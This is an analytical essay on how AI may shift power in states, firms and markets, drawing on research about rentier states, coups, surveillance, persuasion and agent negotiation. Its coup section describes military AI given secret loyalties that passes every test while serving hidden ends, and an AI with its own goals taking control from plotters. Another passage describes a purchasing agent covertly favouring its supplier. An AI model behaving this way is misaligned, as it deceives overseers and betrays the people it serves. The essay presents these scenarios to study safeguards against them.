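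For AI, this suggests that a valuable new source of income does little to free rulers from depending on their citizens while private companies keep that income. The evidence also concerns dictatorships that failed to become democracies, rather than democracies that ceased to be democratic. Norway was a stable democracy with a competent civil service when it found oil, and its oil fund now holds over $300,000 per citizen. A study by Tania Masi and Roberto Ricciuti, which Drago and Laine cite, found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but that those with fairly high levels of democracy beforehand did not. This offers rich democracies limited comfort, because Norwegians kept doing nearly all the work of their economy and state, while the intelligence curse concerns a country where citizens would not.

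### Who would collect the income from AI

Governments could seize so many oil wells because the wells could not be moved, but much of the profit from AI can be. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) models a country in which a foreign multinational supplies the AI, charges local firms a licence fee and books the profit abroad. In this model, a tax on robots is easy to collect but falls on the less profitable part of automation. A tax withheld from the licence fees as they leave the country reaches the AI income, and inequality is lowest when the government pays the proceeds directly to citizens.

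Automation could worsen European governments' finances because they tax work more heavily than capital, so they lose revenue when income moves from workers to owners. *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (2026) estimates that in its main scenario, where public services grow with demand, automation raises value added by 12% but the deficit still rises. Automating public services saves money, but the lost tax outweighs the saving in the EU as a whole and in all but two member states. If foreigners own all the added capital, public finances worsen even when services don't expand. The model leaves out unemployment, which would cut tax receipts further and increase spending on benefits.

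A government in that position needs its remaining taxpayers more than before, although they have less to give, so it is not a rentier. The rentier argument applies best to the few governments that could tax large AI companies at home, chiefly those of the United States and China.

*Position* urges countries to tax AI now, before governments lose their reason to care about citizens. But if the tax brought in enough to run the state, it would create the dependence on AI revenue that the paper warns about. Giving citizens shares in the capital, one of the measures Growiec and colleagues favour, partly avoids this, because the income goes to citizens first and the government still has to tax them to get any of it.

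### The winning coalition

Rulers also need people to keep them in office. *The Logic of Political Survival* (Bueno de Mesquita, Smith, Siverson and Morrow, 2003) sets out selectorate theory, which predicts how rulers will treat everyone else. The selectorate is everyone with some say in who rules. The winning coalition is the part of the selectorate whose support the ruler must keep to stay in office. It may be close to half the voters in a democracy, or a few hundred officers in a military dictatorship. A ruler can reward the coalition with private payoffs, such as cash, contracts and jobs, which go only to its members, or with public goods, such as clean water and safe streets, which everyone enjoys.

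Suppose a country has a million citizens and a budget of $1 billion, and each dollar spent on public goods produces benefits worth $3, spread evenly. If the ruler spends the whole budget on public goods, each citizen receives benefits worth $3,000, whether or not they belong to the coalition. Whether a supporter would prefer cash depends on how many supporters would have to share it.

| Size of winning coalition | Cash per supporter | Public goods per supporter | What supporters prefer |
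|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $1,000,000 | $3,000 | Cash |
| 100,000 | $10,000 | $3,000 | Cash |
| 400,000 | $2,500 | $3,000 | Public goods |
| 500,000 | $2,000 | $3,000 | Public goods |

In the model, a ruler who needs the support of more than a third of the population switches from private rewards to public goods, which are the cheapest way to please so many people. Citizens outside the coalition benefit as a side effect. Under the more realistic assumption of diminishing returns, rulers provide both and shift gradually towards public goods as they need more supporters.

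For a coalition of a given size, a ruler can keep more for himself when the selectorate is larger. A challenger can offer each member of the coalition of 1,000 $1 million this year to change sides, but once in power he can choose a new coalition from the whole selectorate. If the selectorate contains 100,000 people, a supporter who helps him has only a 1% chance of being in the new coalition. The ruler can promise to keep paying her every year. If she values each year's income at 90% of the previous year's, he can match the challenger's offer with about $101,000 a year. In a selectorate of 2,000, her chance would be 50%, and he would have to pay her about $182,000 a year. Rulers can pay supporters less when they are easy to replace, which is why many dictators have maintained mass parties whose members have almost no influence.

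AI agents could shrink the winning coalition. By the arithmetic above, a dictator who needs 400,000 soldiers, police officers, tax collectors and engineers to stay in power provides public goods. If AI does their work and he needs only 1,000 people, he pays those 1,000 and neglects the water supply. But AI could also increase the benefit from each dollar spent on public goods. If each dollar produced $30 of benefits, a ruler would provide public goods once his coalition exceeded about 33,000, so a much smaller group of supporters would still prefer clean water to cash. The outcome depends on whether AI reduces the number of people a ruler needs faster than it reduces the cost of serving everyone.

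In a democracy, the law sets the size of the winning coalition, and better AI does not change the rule that the candidate with more votes wins. The danger is that someone sets that rule aside. Kevin Clarke and Randall Stone argued in 2008 that much of the original statistical support for selectorate theory came from mishandling the effect of democracy itself. The theory also assumes that rulers care only about keeping office and money, which is not true of all rulers.

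### Orders and the power to refuse

*AI-enabled coups* notes in its summary that even dictators today rely on other people to stay in power. Those people can refuse to cooperate. In August 1991, Soviet hardliners who had seized power in Moscow wanted the Russian parliament building taken by force, but officers of the KGB's Alpha unit refused to storm it, and the coup collapsed within days.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-enabled coups*, argue that if AI systems more capable than people staffed the army and the civil service, a leader would no longer need the cooperation of thousands, and a small group or one person could seize power even in an established democracy. Hadshar, in *Extreme power concentration*, describes how designers might train military AI to obey a head of state personally rather than the law, or how somebody might give it a secret loyalty, so that it behaves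 properly in every test while serving another person's ends. Davidson and colleagues also warn that a few officials could get sole access to the most capable systems and use them to build up power gradually.

Replacing soldiers with copies of one AI model can also make an illegal order more likely to succeed. Suppose the order needs 20 units to obey, and each human commander independently has a 10% chance of refusing. All 20 then obey only 12% of the time. If copies of one AI model run the units and all make the same decision, with a 10% chance of refusing, the order succeeds 90% of the time. The actual gap is smaller because human commanders watch each other, so their refusals are not independent.

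By the same arithmetic, a model designed to refuse illegal orders reliably would stop the coup at all 20 units, and fear, ambition or tribal loyalty would not sway it as they do human officers. Refusal can therefore survive automation, but the decision moves from many people at the moment of the order to the few who train the model months earlier and decide whose instructions it follows.

Most of the safeguards that Davidson and colleagues propose concern those few people. AI companies should make and enforce rules against misuse, audit their systems for secret loyalties, and share their most capable systems with several outside parties. Governments should set principles for their own use of AI, supervise the leading companies more closely and buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) adds that data centres and key parts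 of the chip supply chain should be spread across democratic countries.

Buying from several suppliers reduces the risk of a coup only if no single supplier's system is enough to carry one out. If each of two suppliers has a 5% chance of having sold a disloyal system, and a coup needs both systems, the risk falls to 0.25%. But if either system is enough, the risk rises to nearly 10%, and the government would be safer with one supplier. Hadshar notes that a few battalions have sometimes seized a country by persuading the rest of the army to stay out of it, so one system may well be enough. For several suppliers to be safer than one, each supplier's share of the force would have to be small, or the other systems would have to be able to stop a disloyal one.

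Hadshar expects that people in authority may remove safeguards that become inconvenient. She is more hopeful about motives, since most powerful people stand to lose if one rival takes everything. She also names several developments that would work against concentration of power, such as competition that keeps giving customers better models or slower companies catching up with the leader.

A reader who commented on *AI-enabled coups* online raised a different objection, that anyone who takes power with AI instead of people has to trust the AI and has few people left to check it. If the AI has goals of its own, the plotter has handed it control of the country. Rulers have always faced a similar risk from palace guards. This risk should deter careful plotters, but not those who are sure the AI is loyal, and plotters have a strong motive to convince themselves that it is.

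### Facial recognition and the police in China

Police forces already use AI to do some of the work of watching a population, though an automated army is still speculation. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) matched 9,267 reports of protests, demands and threats in China between 2014 and 2020 with local governments' purchases from facial-recognition companies. When unrest in a prefecture, an administrative area below the province, was one standard deviation higher, police purchases of facial recognition were about 0.2 standard deviations higher in the next quarter. A standard deviation is the typical distance of a figure from its average.

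A third factor, such as fast local growth, might have caused both the unrest and the purchases. Beraja and colleagues therefore also estimated the effect on purchases using only unrest predicted by local weather, which affects whether people gather and how easily the police can move. This estimate was larger, between 0.35 and 0.38.

Whether the technology reduces unrest is harder to establish, because police buy most of it where they expect trouble. Variation in weather again offers a way around this problem. Weather that usually brings more unrest had about a quarter less effect in prefectures whose police had accumulated one standard deviation more facial recognition. A similar increase in both facial recognition and high-resolution cameras halved the effect. Cameras without the software made no difference, and neither did AI bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools.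 The estimate for facial recognition alone is fairly imprecise, so the direction of the result is more trustworthy than the figure of a quarter.

Police forces that bought the technology hired fewer people a year later, and more of the new recruits worked at desks. This is a small step towards needing fewer officers on the street, where they may have to face a crowd of their neighbours. But most of the weather's effect on unrest remained, and police still had to make the arrests. The revolt model holds the success of repression constant, but in China repression seems to become more successful as the police accumulate equipment, which strengthens the model's prediction that richer economies will turn to repression. The purchases also led the companies that sold the technology to write more software for both governments and private customers, which helped pay for the next generation of the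 technology.

### When rulers gain from a divided public

A government that has revenue and obedient officials may still need majority support for its policies. Rulers have long tried to produce majorities with schoolbooks, broadcasts and party newspapers, which are slow and imprecise. *Polarization by Design* (Kunievsky 2025) examines what they would do if AI made opinion easy to change. In its model, a ruling elite without rivals would aim for an even split in public opinion rather than unanimous support.

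In the model, the elite chooses between two policies each year, and chance determines which one it wants. It gets a payoff for carrying out that policy, but needs the support of at least half the public to do so. It can change people's minds at a cost that rises more than proportionally with the size of the shift. Opinion then stays the same until somebody moves it again.

Suppose a policy is worth 1 to the elite, and shifting a share *x* of the public costs 25*x*². Shifting 10% of people costs 0.25 and shifting 20% costs 1, so the elite would shift at most 20% to get a single policy. The elite plans over two years, weights them equally, and thinks it is equally likely to want either policy next year. At the start, 60% of the public supports policy A, which the elite also wants this year.

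If the elite leaves opinion alone, it gets policy A this year at no cost, but there is a 50% chance that it will want policy B next year and have to spend 0.25 to bring support for A down to half, so its expected cost is 0.125. If it instead spends about 0.02 this year to lower support for A to 57%, its expected cost next year falls to about 0.06, for a total of about 0.08. An elite that already has a majority therefore pays to weaken it, because when the public is divided, a small shift in opinion is enough to secure a majority for whichever policy the elite later wants.

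Kunievsky proves that in this model a single elite never moves opinion further from an even split, however far ahead it plans, and leaves opinion there once it is evenly split. Lower persuasion costs speed up the move toward an even split. In one example, 90% of the public supports policy A and the elite wants B. The elite won't bear the cost of 4 to get B, so the consensus survives. If persuasion costs a tenth as much, the elite spends 0.4 and leaves the public evenly split. Even a benevolent government has the same reason to keep the public divided if it expects to change its mind. Better forecasting would weaken this motive in normal times, since an elite that knows what it will want has less need to insure against changing its mind.

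When support for policy A starts at 60%, a single elite divides the public, but an elite with a rival unites it. Suppose a second elite takes over next year and always wants the opposite policy. This successor could win over an evenly split public at almost no cost. With the same numbers as before, the first elite now does best to raise support for policy A from 60% to 70%. That costs 0.25 and makes the majority just large enough that overturning it isn't worthwhile for the rival. In return, the first elite has a 50% chance of getting the policy it wants next year as well, which is worth 0.5. Kunievsky calls such a position a "semi-lock".

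The effect lasts only while persuasion is fairly expensive. If its cost fell to a third, a safe majority would have to be 85%, and the first elite would no longer pay for one. In Kunievsky's simulations over many years, rival elites likewise keep opinion cohesive when persuasion is costly and drive it to an even split when persuasion is very cheap.

The model measures division only by how evenly opinion is split, and does not account for how much the two sides dislike each other. It also assumes that only the elite in office can persuade anyone, although in most democracies the opposition, newspapers and people's relatives constantly try to persuade them too.

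### How cheap persuasion has become

The prediction depends on what it costs to move opinion, and experiments from 2026 give two very different impressions of that cost. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., June 2026) found that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. Donations are useful evidence because people may tell a researcher that they have changed their minds when they haven't, but they don't usually pay to keep up the pretence. The result also bears on the winning coalition, because parties have long needed many volunteers to knock on doors, and a leader who can replace them with AI has one fewer group to please.

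Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla tested a method closer to what a secretive ruler might try in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (November 2026). In an experiment with 3,160 people, a chatbot covertly argued against participants' views on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. Eight weeks of this moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, while a single openly persuasive conversation moved it by 21.

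Hidden persuasion still looks expensive in Kunievsky's terms, while open persuasion looks cheap. At 1 point every eight weeks, lowering a policy's support from 60% to 50% would take about a year and a half, even if the effects kept adding up and nobody argued back. But 1 point is enough to swing a country that is already evenly split, and the model predicts that a single elite would want the country split that way.

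Open persuasion works much faster, but the person being persuaded knows it is happening and can ask a different chatbot for the opposite case. A ruler who wanted the full 21 points for himself would have to keep his opponents' systems away from the public. He would need to control the companies that supply them or have officials willing to block them.

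## Who decides inside firms

Managers depend on their subordinates much as rulers do. A regional manager cannot visit every branch each week, so she leaves many decisions to people who know the branches better. AI agents could tell her what her subordinates know, help them manage without her, or take over the decisions. Economists have studied these possibilities by adding AI to older theories of the firm.

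### Routine problems and exceptions

Luis Garicano proposed in 2000 that firms have hierarchies because experts' time is scarce. Workers handle routine problems and pass the exceptions up to someone who knows more. In a law firm, for example, a junior lawyer drafts ordinary leases and takes one with an unusual clause to a partner.

*Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (Ide and Talamàs, 2025) adds AI agents to this model. Each person has knowledge *z*, the share of problems she can solve. A worker attempts one problem and produces one unit of output if she solves it. If she gets stuck, she can ask a more knowledgeable person, called a solver. Each question takes a share *h* of the solver's time, whether or not the solver knows the answer, so one solver can support 1/(*h*(1 − *z*)) workers with knowledge *z*. If *h* is one half, a solver can support two workers who know nothing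 or ten who can each solve 80% of problems.

In equilibrium, the most knowledgeable people become solvers, and the best solvers work with the best workers, who ask fewer questions, so their teams can be larger. AI agents all have the same level of knowledge, and any firm can rent them. AI is "basic" if it knows as much as a pre-AI worker and "advanced" if it knows as much as a pre-AI solver. Autonomous agents can do the work or answer questions, while advice-only agents can only answer questions. The table applies the model to an economy in which *h* is one half and people's knowledge is spread evenly between 0 and 1. Basic AI can solve 42.5% of problems and advanced AI can solve 85%.

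| | Before AI | Basic, autonomous | Advanced, autonomous | Basic, advice only | Advanced, advice only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People who are solvers | 24% | 47% | 15% | 19% | 2% |
| Least knowledgeable person earns | 0.36 | 0.27 | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.85 |
| Most knowledgeable person earns | 1.58 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 1.56 | 1.24 |
| Output of smallest team | 1.5 | 1.1 | 1.7 | 0.9 | 1.7 |
| Output of largest team | 8.5 | 3.5 | 13.3 | 10.4 | 112 |

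Basic autonomous AI does routine work cheaply, so the best experts switch from helping people to supervising agents. The remaining workers have to take their questions to less knowledgeable solvers, many of whom were workers before AI. Ide and Talamàs cite a study of investment banks in which junior analysts lost contact with senior partners once AI did the tasks they used to share. In the model's example, the bottom 61% of people earn less than before and the rest earn more. The largest teams become smaller because agents with basic knowledge need help with many problems. Ide and Talamàs (2024), in an earlier draft of *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy*, calculate that in an economy of 100 million people, the number of two-layer firms would rise from 23.6 million to 46.7 million. More people decide difficult cases. Teams shrink for experts who used to help the best workers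 and grow for experts who used to help workers less knowledgeable than AI.

Advanced autonomous AI moves people in the opposite direction. The least knowledgeable third of people take their questions to an AI agent, which can answer more of them than many of the solvers they used to ask, and the weaker solvers go back to routine work. The bottom 63% and the top 5% gain. The people in between, who had been good workers or middling solvers, lose because AI now does the same work more cheaply. The largest firms grow, and each consists of one expert supervising about 13 agents, so a firm can sell a great deal while employing almost nobody.

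Advice-only AI benefits people with little knowledge the most. It cannot compete with them for routine work, and because spare computing power has no other use in the model, the rent on computing power falls to zero and these workers keep the full value of the AI's advice. Experts earn less than they would with autonomous AI, since they cannot use advice-only AI for routine work and may have to compete with it as advisers. Total output is also lower, so a law that restricted agents to giving advice would reduce both inequality and output.

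The distinction may explain why studies of AI at work seem to disagree. Experiments with chat assistants usually find that the least skilled workers gain the most. But a study of American job advertisements found that after ChatGPT appeared, openings fell for entry-level office work and rose for executives. Ide and Talamàs argue that the experiments tested AI that only gives advice, while firms were already treating AI more like a basic co-worker.

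The most knowledgeable people gain only if AI knows less than they do. If AI could solve every problem, they would lose too. If computing power were so plentiful that agents could do all the available work, everyone who knew less than AI would be unemployed. As AI improves, it becomes less safe to assume that its knowledge and computing power will stay limited enough to prevent these outcomes.

### How many people one manager can oversee

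If AI reduces the time a manager spends on each subordinate, a company needs fewer managers. A company with 10,000 front-line workers and four levels of management has 1,111 managers if each oversees 10 people. To manage the same workers with three levels, each manager would have to oversee about 21.5 people on average, and the company would need only about 490 managers. *The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (2026) derives this link between fewer levels and larger teams, and finds that the pressure to replace people can be greatest at the middle levels.

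Farach (2026), in *AI as Coordination-Compressing Capital*, asks whether teams can keep growing indefinitely. A person may still have to make decisions that are consequential and hard to undo. In a newsroom, AI can draft routine briefs, but an editor has to decide whether to run a contested story. If each subordinate takes up 10% of a manager's time, she can oversee 10 people. If decisions that AI cannot take over take up 2 of those 10 percentage points, she can never oversee more than 50 people, and she can oversee about 36 once AI has cut the other 8 points by nine tenths. If AI can take over everything, there is no limit. Farach's assumption about these remaining decisions also implies that, in the long run, pay differences among managers depend on how quickly each can make them. Nobody has measured how much of a manager's time such decisions take, so the model cannot be used to predict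 how flat companies will become.

Teams might also get smaller before they get larger. In *Generative AI and Organizational Structure in the Knowledge Economy* (2025), early AI lets less skilled people do entry-level work, but they need expert help more often. In another version of the model, firms need fewer front-line workers but about as many experts. In both cases, each expert supports fewer people at first, and more only when AI becomes good enough to reduce the need for expert help. A company that removes managers in anticipation of larger teams could find that nobody has time to deal with the exceptions.

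### A better-informed boss

In these models, everyone wants the same thing from a decision, but in Aghion and Tirole's theory of formal and real authority, a boss and her subordinate may prefer different projects. The boss learns which project she wants with probability *E*, and the subordinate learns which he wants with probability *e*. She chooses if she is informed, and approves his proposal if only he is informed. The subordinate therefore decides with probability (1 − *E*)*e*.

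Suppose the boss is informed about a decision with probability *E* and the subordinate with probability *e*, and the subordinate decides only when he is informed and the boss is not. If *E* is 0.3 and *e* is 0.6, the subordinate decides 42% of the time. If AI then reads every report and invoice for the boss and raises *E* to 0.9, the subordinate decides 6% of the time, although he knows as much as before and his job description is the same.

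The subordinate may also try less hard. Studying projects takes effort, and it benefits him only when the boss does not know enough to overrule him. If the cost of his effort rises with the square of *e*, his best *e* is proportional to 1 − *E*, and it drops from 0.6 to about 0.09. He then decides less than 1% of the time. This also hurts the boss, because neither of them knows what to do in 9% of cases, compared with 4% if the subordinate had kept up his effort.

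Aghion and Tirole suggest that a boss may want to give up some control to keep her subordinates interested. She can do this by taking on so much work that she cannot check everything, which makes her promise not to interfere believable. AI makes that promise less believable, because a boss who can check any decision in seconds will be tempted to do so.

Who holds real authority depends on who uses the AI. If the subordinate uses it to raise his chance of being informed (*e*) to 0.9 while the boss's chance (*E*) stays at 0.3, he decides 63% of the time. If both reach 0.9, he decides 9% of the time, because the boss decides whenever she is informed. Giving everyone in a company the same AI system therefore shifts real authority upwards, unless the people at the top are too busy to use it.

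### A boss who approves what AI proposes

A boss who has an AI system may not understand decisions any better than before. Suppose the system makes a recommendation in 90% of cases, but she can judge only the 30% she could judge without it, and she approves the rest without reading them. Most of her subordinate's authority then passes to the system, and she gains none.

| | Boss decides | Subordinate decides | AI system decides | Nobody knows what to do |
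|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 30% | 42% | – | 28% |
| AI informs the boss, who understands the choice | 90% | 6% | – | 4% |
| AI proposes, and the boss approves what she cannot judge | 30% | 6% | 60% | 4% |

A manager can sensibly approve an AI system's proposals without reading everything herself, since reading everything would defeat the purpose of having the system. Her loss of control matters only where the proposals differ from what she would have chosen with full information. Those differences come partly from chance errors and partly from the supplier, which trains the system, sets its defaults and updates it.

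For example, a purchasing agent might favour its supplier's cloud services slightly more often than they deserve. If a company makes 10,000 purchases a year, the boss approves 6,000 of them unread, and the bias changes 2% of those, the company would make about 120 purchases it would not have chosen. A manager who re-examined 100 of the unread decisions at random would expect to find only two such purchases, and each would probably look like an honest judgment call. If thousands of companies use the same agent, their purchases are all biased towards the same supplier.

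A company can recover some control by comparing two suppliers' systems, or by keeping a few people who still make decisions without AI. Both options cost money, and the second becomes harder once the people who knew how to make those decisions have left.

### Moving local knowledge to headquarters

People often have the right to overrule someone because they own the assets that person works with. In *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) ask how AI changes who should own those assets. They start from Friedrich Hayek's claim that no central planner can collect the local knowledge that good decisions depend on, and apply it within firms.

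In one model, a headquarters works with two local managers, who might run two cafés in a chain. Each party makes an effort that no contract can specify, such as learning what people in the neighbourhood like to eat. They then divide the income by the Shapley value, which pays each party the average amount it adds across all the orders in which the parties could join. A manager who owns her café could earn something without headquarters, so she keeps more of what her effort brings in and puts in more effort.

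Whether central or local ownership is better depends on two numbers. *λ* is the factor by which an effort yields more when headquarters directs both cafés together. *α* is the share of the return on her effort that a manager could get from her own café by herself. Central ownership multiplies part of her incentive by *λ*, while local ownership adds a fallback worth 3*α* on the same scale. Headquarters always makes more effort under central ownership, so central ownership is certain to produce more if *λ* is greater than 1 + 3*α*. If *α* is 0.2, that threshold is 1.6.

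This comparison assumes that headquarters can run a café without its manager. If only she knows how to run it profitably, headquarters gains nothing from owning the ovens, because it still cannot use them without her. Taking ownership from her would remove her fallback and lead her to put in less effort. Local ownership is then always better, however much the cafés would gain from coordination. This changes if AI lets headquarters learn what she knows from sales records, messages and cameras. Headquarters can then acquire her knowledge along with the ovens, and the condition for central ownership applies again.

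Headquarters also has to be able to process what it collects. If it can handle only *K* of the *N* cafés, the condition becomes *λ* > (*N*/*K*)(1 + *α*(*N* + 1)/(*N* − 1)). With 100 cafés and *α* at 0.2, *λ* must exceed 4.8 if headquarters can handle 25 cafés, 2.4 if it can handle 50, and 1.2 if it can handle all of them. AI that reads more and faster raises *K*, so even modest gains from coordination become enough to justify central ownership.

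Brynjolfsson and Hitzig predict larger firms and less freedom for local managers. In the 1980s, the American chain Mrs. Fields Cookies already had a computer system that told each shop when to mix dough and when to hand out free samples. "We have removed the decision-making process from the store level," its co-founder Debbi Fields said. Ide and Talamàs predict smaller firms if AI is basic. The forecasts differ because Ide and Talamàs assume that a firm's size is limited by the time experts spend answering questions, and that separate teams gain nothing from acting together. Their forecast is more plausible if AI mainly helps with routine work, while Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's is more plausible if AI mainly helps shops, warehouses and suppliers coordinate their plans.

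### Knowledge that comes from acting

Some local knowledge does not exist until somebody acts, whereas the café model assumes the manager already has it and AI can copy it. A manager who puts Georgian cheese bread on the menu finds out whether her street will buy it. If headquarters sets the menu and keeps to the usual sandwiches, its system gets better at predicting their sales but gets no data on the bread.

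Headquarters could order its own experiments, and a chain of 100 cafés can run more of them than any single owner. But headquarters would test only the ideas that occurred to people or systems there, while 100 managers who know different streets would try different things. A manager also has less reason to experiment if the chain can use her discoveries without her. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept that central control may weaken people's bargaining power and their incentive to learn. They also expect local decisions to keep an advantage during turbulence and innovation, when records of the past are a poor guide.

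They also argue that centralisation is limited because AI has little data on rare cases and some decisions cannot wait for a distant computer. A signal takes minutes to reach Mars, so a rover there has to steer itself. Such delays are a reason to decide locally, but the local decision-maker could be another machine. Similarly, an AI agent in each café could run experiments and adapt the menu, which would keep decisions in the neighbourhood but leave the manager without a role.

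Laws that require a human decision, such as licensing rules for doctors and pilots, protect people more directly. These laws guarantee formal authority, but the person who signs off keeps real authority only if she has the time and knowledge to refuse.

### Evidence from companies that adopted AI

Ewens and Giroud (2025), in *Corporate Hierarchy*, measured management layers at more than 3,100 American public companies, using online CVs from 2016 to 2023. They inferred rank from job moves. If many people move from job A to job B and few move back, B probably ranks higher, and if people move both ways, the two are probably in the same layer. The average company had ten layers. Companies had fewer layers after they adopted AI. *Firm Investments in Artificial Intelligence Technologies and Changes in Workforce Composition* had similarly found that firms investing in AI came to have a larger share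 of junior staff and smaller shares of middle managers and senior staff. Most of this evidence predates companies' use of AI agents. Flattening may have drawbacks, since companies with more layers were more profitable and had steadier share prices, although Ewens and Giroud caution that this is only a correlation.

More recent data suggest that companies can become flatter without cutting managers. Kharazian, Simon and Stevens (2026), in *A New Look at AI's Impact on Jobs*, matched payments to AI vendors with workforce records at 21,559 American firms up to February 2026. They counted a firm as an adopter once it had spent at least $100 a month on AI for three consecutive months, and compared it with firms that adopted later and spent similar amounts per employee. The third of adopters that spent the most, about $34 per employee a month, grew their headcount by 10.2% over the next two years.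 Their entry-level staff grew by 12.0% and their managers by about 7%, so managers' share of the workforce fell by 1.5 percentage points. Among lighter spenders, which spent about $3 per employee a month, headcount did not change measurably and managers' share rose by 0.7 points.

The rise among light users would fit the prediction that teams shrink before they grow, if light use is an early stage of adoption. But the two groups also differ in size and industry. Heavy spenders averaged 27 employees before adoption, against 193 for light spenders, and nearly two thirds of the heavy spenders were in information, finance or professional services. With or without AI, growing small firms usually hire junior staff faster than managers. Comparing these firms with later adopters deals with much of this problem, but the headcount of heavy spenders was already on a different path in 3 of the 11 months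 tested before adoption. The tests found no such difference for the managers' share. The authors work for Ramp, which processes the payments, and Revelio Labs, which supplies the workforce data.

These firms added staff, whereas Brynjolfsson and Hitzig cite earlier research in which firms that invested heavily in information technology grew mainly in sales. Neither result settles whether AI agents make firms larger, because the heavy spenders in the newer study are too small to represent the companies that dominate an industry.

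Larger teams are already common in the United States. The average manager had 12 direct reports in April 2026, according to Fortune (2026), which attributes the increase partly to AI and partly to cost-cutting that companies justify with AI. In June, Fortune (2026) said that removing management layers was still far from mainstream and concentrated in companies with advanced digital systems.

Fewer layers of management can mean either more delegation or less. A chain that dismisses its area managers might let shop managers set their own prices, or it might have software at headquarters set every price. The chain would look equally flat in CV data either way. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig list AI's effect on who holds decision-making authority among the questions researchers have yet to test. The closest evidence concerns older technology. In 2014, the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found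 that information technology, which helps people solve problems themselves, moved decisions down the hierarchy, while communication technology moved them up. An AI agent could move decisions in either direction, because it can help a shop manager set prices and also report her sales to headquarters every minute.

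## Who gains when agents buy, sell and negotiate

Agents that set shops' prices will increasingly deal with agents that shop for customers. The side with the better agent may get the better price. The company that supplies the customers' agents may also gain, because it influences which shops those agents consider and can charge shops to be included.

### Unequal agents

People and firms can differ in whether they have an agent, how good it is and how many they can run. *Agentic Inequality* (Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues, 2025) calls these dimensions availability, quality and quantity. Quality covers an agent's reasoning, speed and reliability, and the tools and databases it can use. It also includes disposition, since a pushy agent may haggle better but would be bad at customer service.

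These advantages can multiply. Suppose one shopper's agents check 500 offers a day and find bargains in 4% of them, while her neighbour's only agent checks 50 and finds bargains in 2%. She gets 20 bargains a day and he gets one. Even two people with identical agents can get different results if one is better at explaining what she wants.

Sharp and colleagues argue that agents differ from earlier technology because they compete directly with each other on their owners' behalf. A neighbour's better agent may secure a flat that a tenant wanted, whereas her faster laptop would do him no harm. Some of these advantages disappear once everyone has them. In *The Coasean Singularity?*, Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025) give the example of job applications. One applicant gains by having an agent write hundreds of tailored letters, but if every applicant does this, employers have far more to read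 and find it harder to pick the right person.

### What a better agent is worth

In December 2025, 69 employees of the AI company Anthropic let agents trade their belongings. Each agent had $100 to spend and could not consult its owner once trading began. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) reports that the agents struck 186 deals worth just over $4,000. The company also ran two simulated markets with the same people and goods, in which each person's agent was equally likely to be Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model at the time, or the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

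For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more than Haiku as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. The average price was about $20. A broken folding bike sold for $65 when Opus was the seller and $38 when Haiku sold it to the same buyer. People represented by Haiku, the weaker agent, didn't seem to notice the disadvantage. Participants rated the fairness of Opus's deals 4.05 on average and Haiku's 4.06, where 4 meant fair to both sides.

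If buyer and seller both upgrade to Opus, the two effects almost cancel and the price changes by about 23 cents, but both sides pay for a more expensive model. Neither wants to go back to Haiku while the other keeps Opus, much as neither law firm in the earlier example wanted to go back to junior lawyers, but here the model's supplier collects part of the gain. Opus users also completed about two more deals each, so upgrading did more than move money between the two sides. Anthropic sells both models, so it benefits from evidence that the better one is worth paying for.

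Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) found similar effects with older models in *The Automated but Risky Game*, where agents haggled over electronics, vehicles and houses at realistic prices. Buyers with weak agents paid a strong seller 1% to 2% more than buyers with strong agents did. Sellers with weak agents received 7% to 14% less from a strong buyer than sellers with strong agents did. The average price was above $1.4 million, so the results mostly reflect property, and an extra 2% came to nearly $30,000. Agents with large budgets also bargained less hard, so a rich customer who tells her agent what she can afford may pay more.

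A cheap agent may be good enough to avoid the worst mistakes. Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, ran 9,840 negotiations over supply contracts between nine models. The three most basic models accepted a contract that lost money for one side in 19% of negotiations, the middle group did so in 0.6%, and the best group never did. But a better model still took a larger share from a weaker one made by the same company. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 earned an average of $931 when selling to the smaller GPT-5-mini, which earned $680 when the roles were reversed.

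When models from different companies negotiated, capability poorly predicted which one got the better deal. Alibaba's best model kept 27% of the gains when it sold to the best models from Google and OpenAI. A firm that chooses an agent by its score on general tests could pick a poor negotiator.

The agents' patience affected the split more than their capability did. In Ariel Rubinstein's 1982 model of haggling, two parties take turns making offers, and the deal loses value with each refusal. The party that loses less from delay can hold out for more. Liang and Xu told the agents how fast the deal would lose value for each side. When the deal lost 10% of its value a round for the buyer and 60% for the seller, buyers got 71% of the gains. When the figures were reversed, buyers got 40%. In the corresponding equilibrium, buyers would get about 91% and 13%, so the agents settled much closer to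 an even split than theory predicts.

The researchers told the agents in this experiment how patient the other side was. Without such an announcement, a landlord's agent has no reason to believe a prospective tenant's agent that claims it can wait forever, particularly if the tenant has to leave her current home on Friday. So although anyone, rich or poor, can tell an agent to be patient, the side that can really wait would probably keep its advantage. Aggressive instructions had no significant effect in Anthropic's experiment, perhaps because they changed how an agent talked but not what its owner stood to lose.

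In *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026), agents based on five models bargained over used cars, and in some trials only one side had the relevant information. In every model, the side without it got the larger share of the gains, the opposite of what standard theory predicts. Companies that know a lot about their customers would want to train this weakness out of their agents, so the customers' advantage may not last.

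### Charging for access to customers

Suppose a merchant earns a profit of 100, before fees, through a dominant agent service. If the service left her out, some customers would still find her, and she would earn 30. She is therefore better off paying any fee below 70 than being left out, so a service that can make a take-it-or-leave-it offer can charge her nearly 70.

If the two sides bargain, the fee also depends on what the service would lose without her. Under Nash's rule, a service with no alternative splits the 70 equally with her and gets 35. If it could instead send her customers to a rival shop for a fee of 60, the two sides split only the remaining 10, and she pays 65. The service can easily replace a shop that sells ordinary phone chargers, but not a brand that customers ask for by name.

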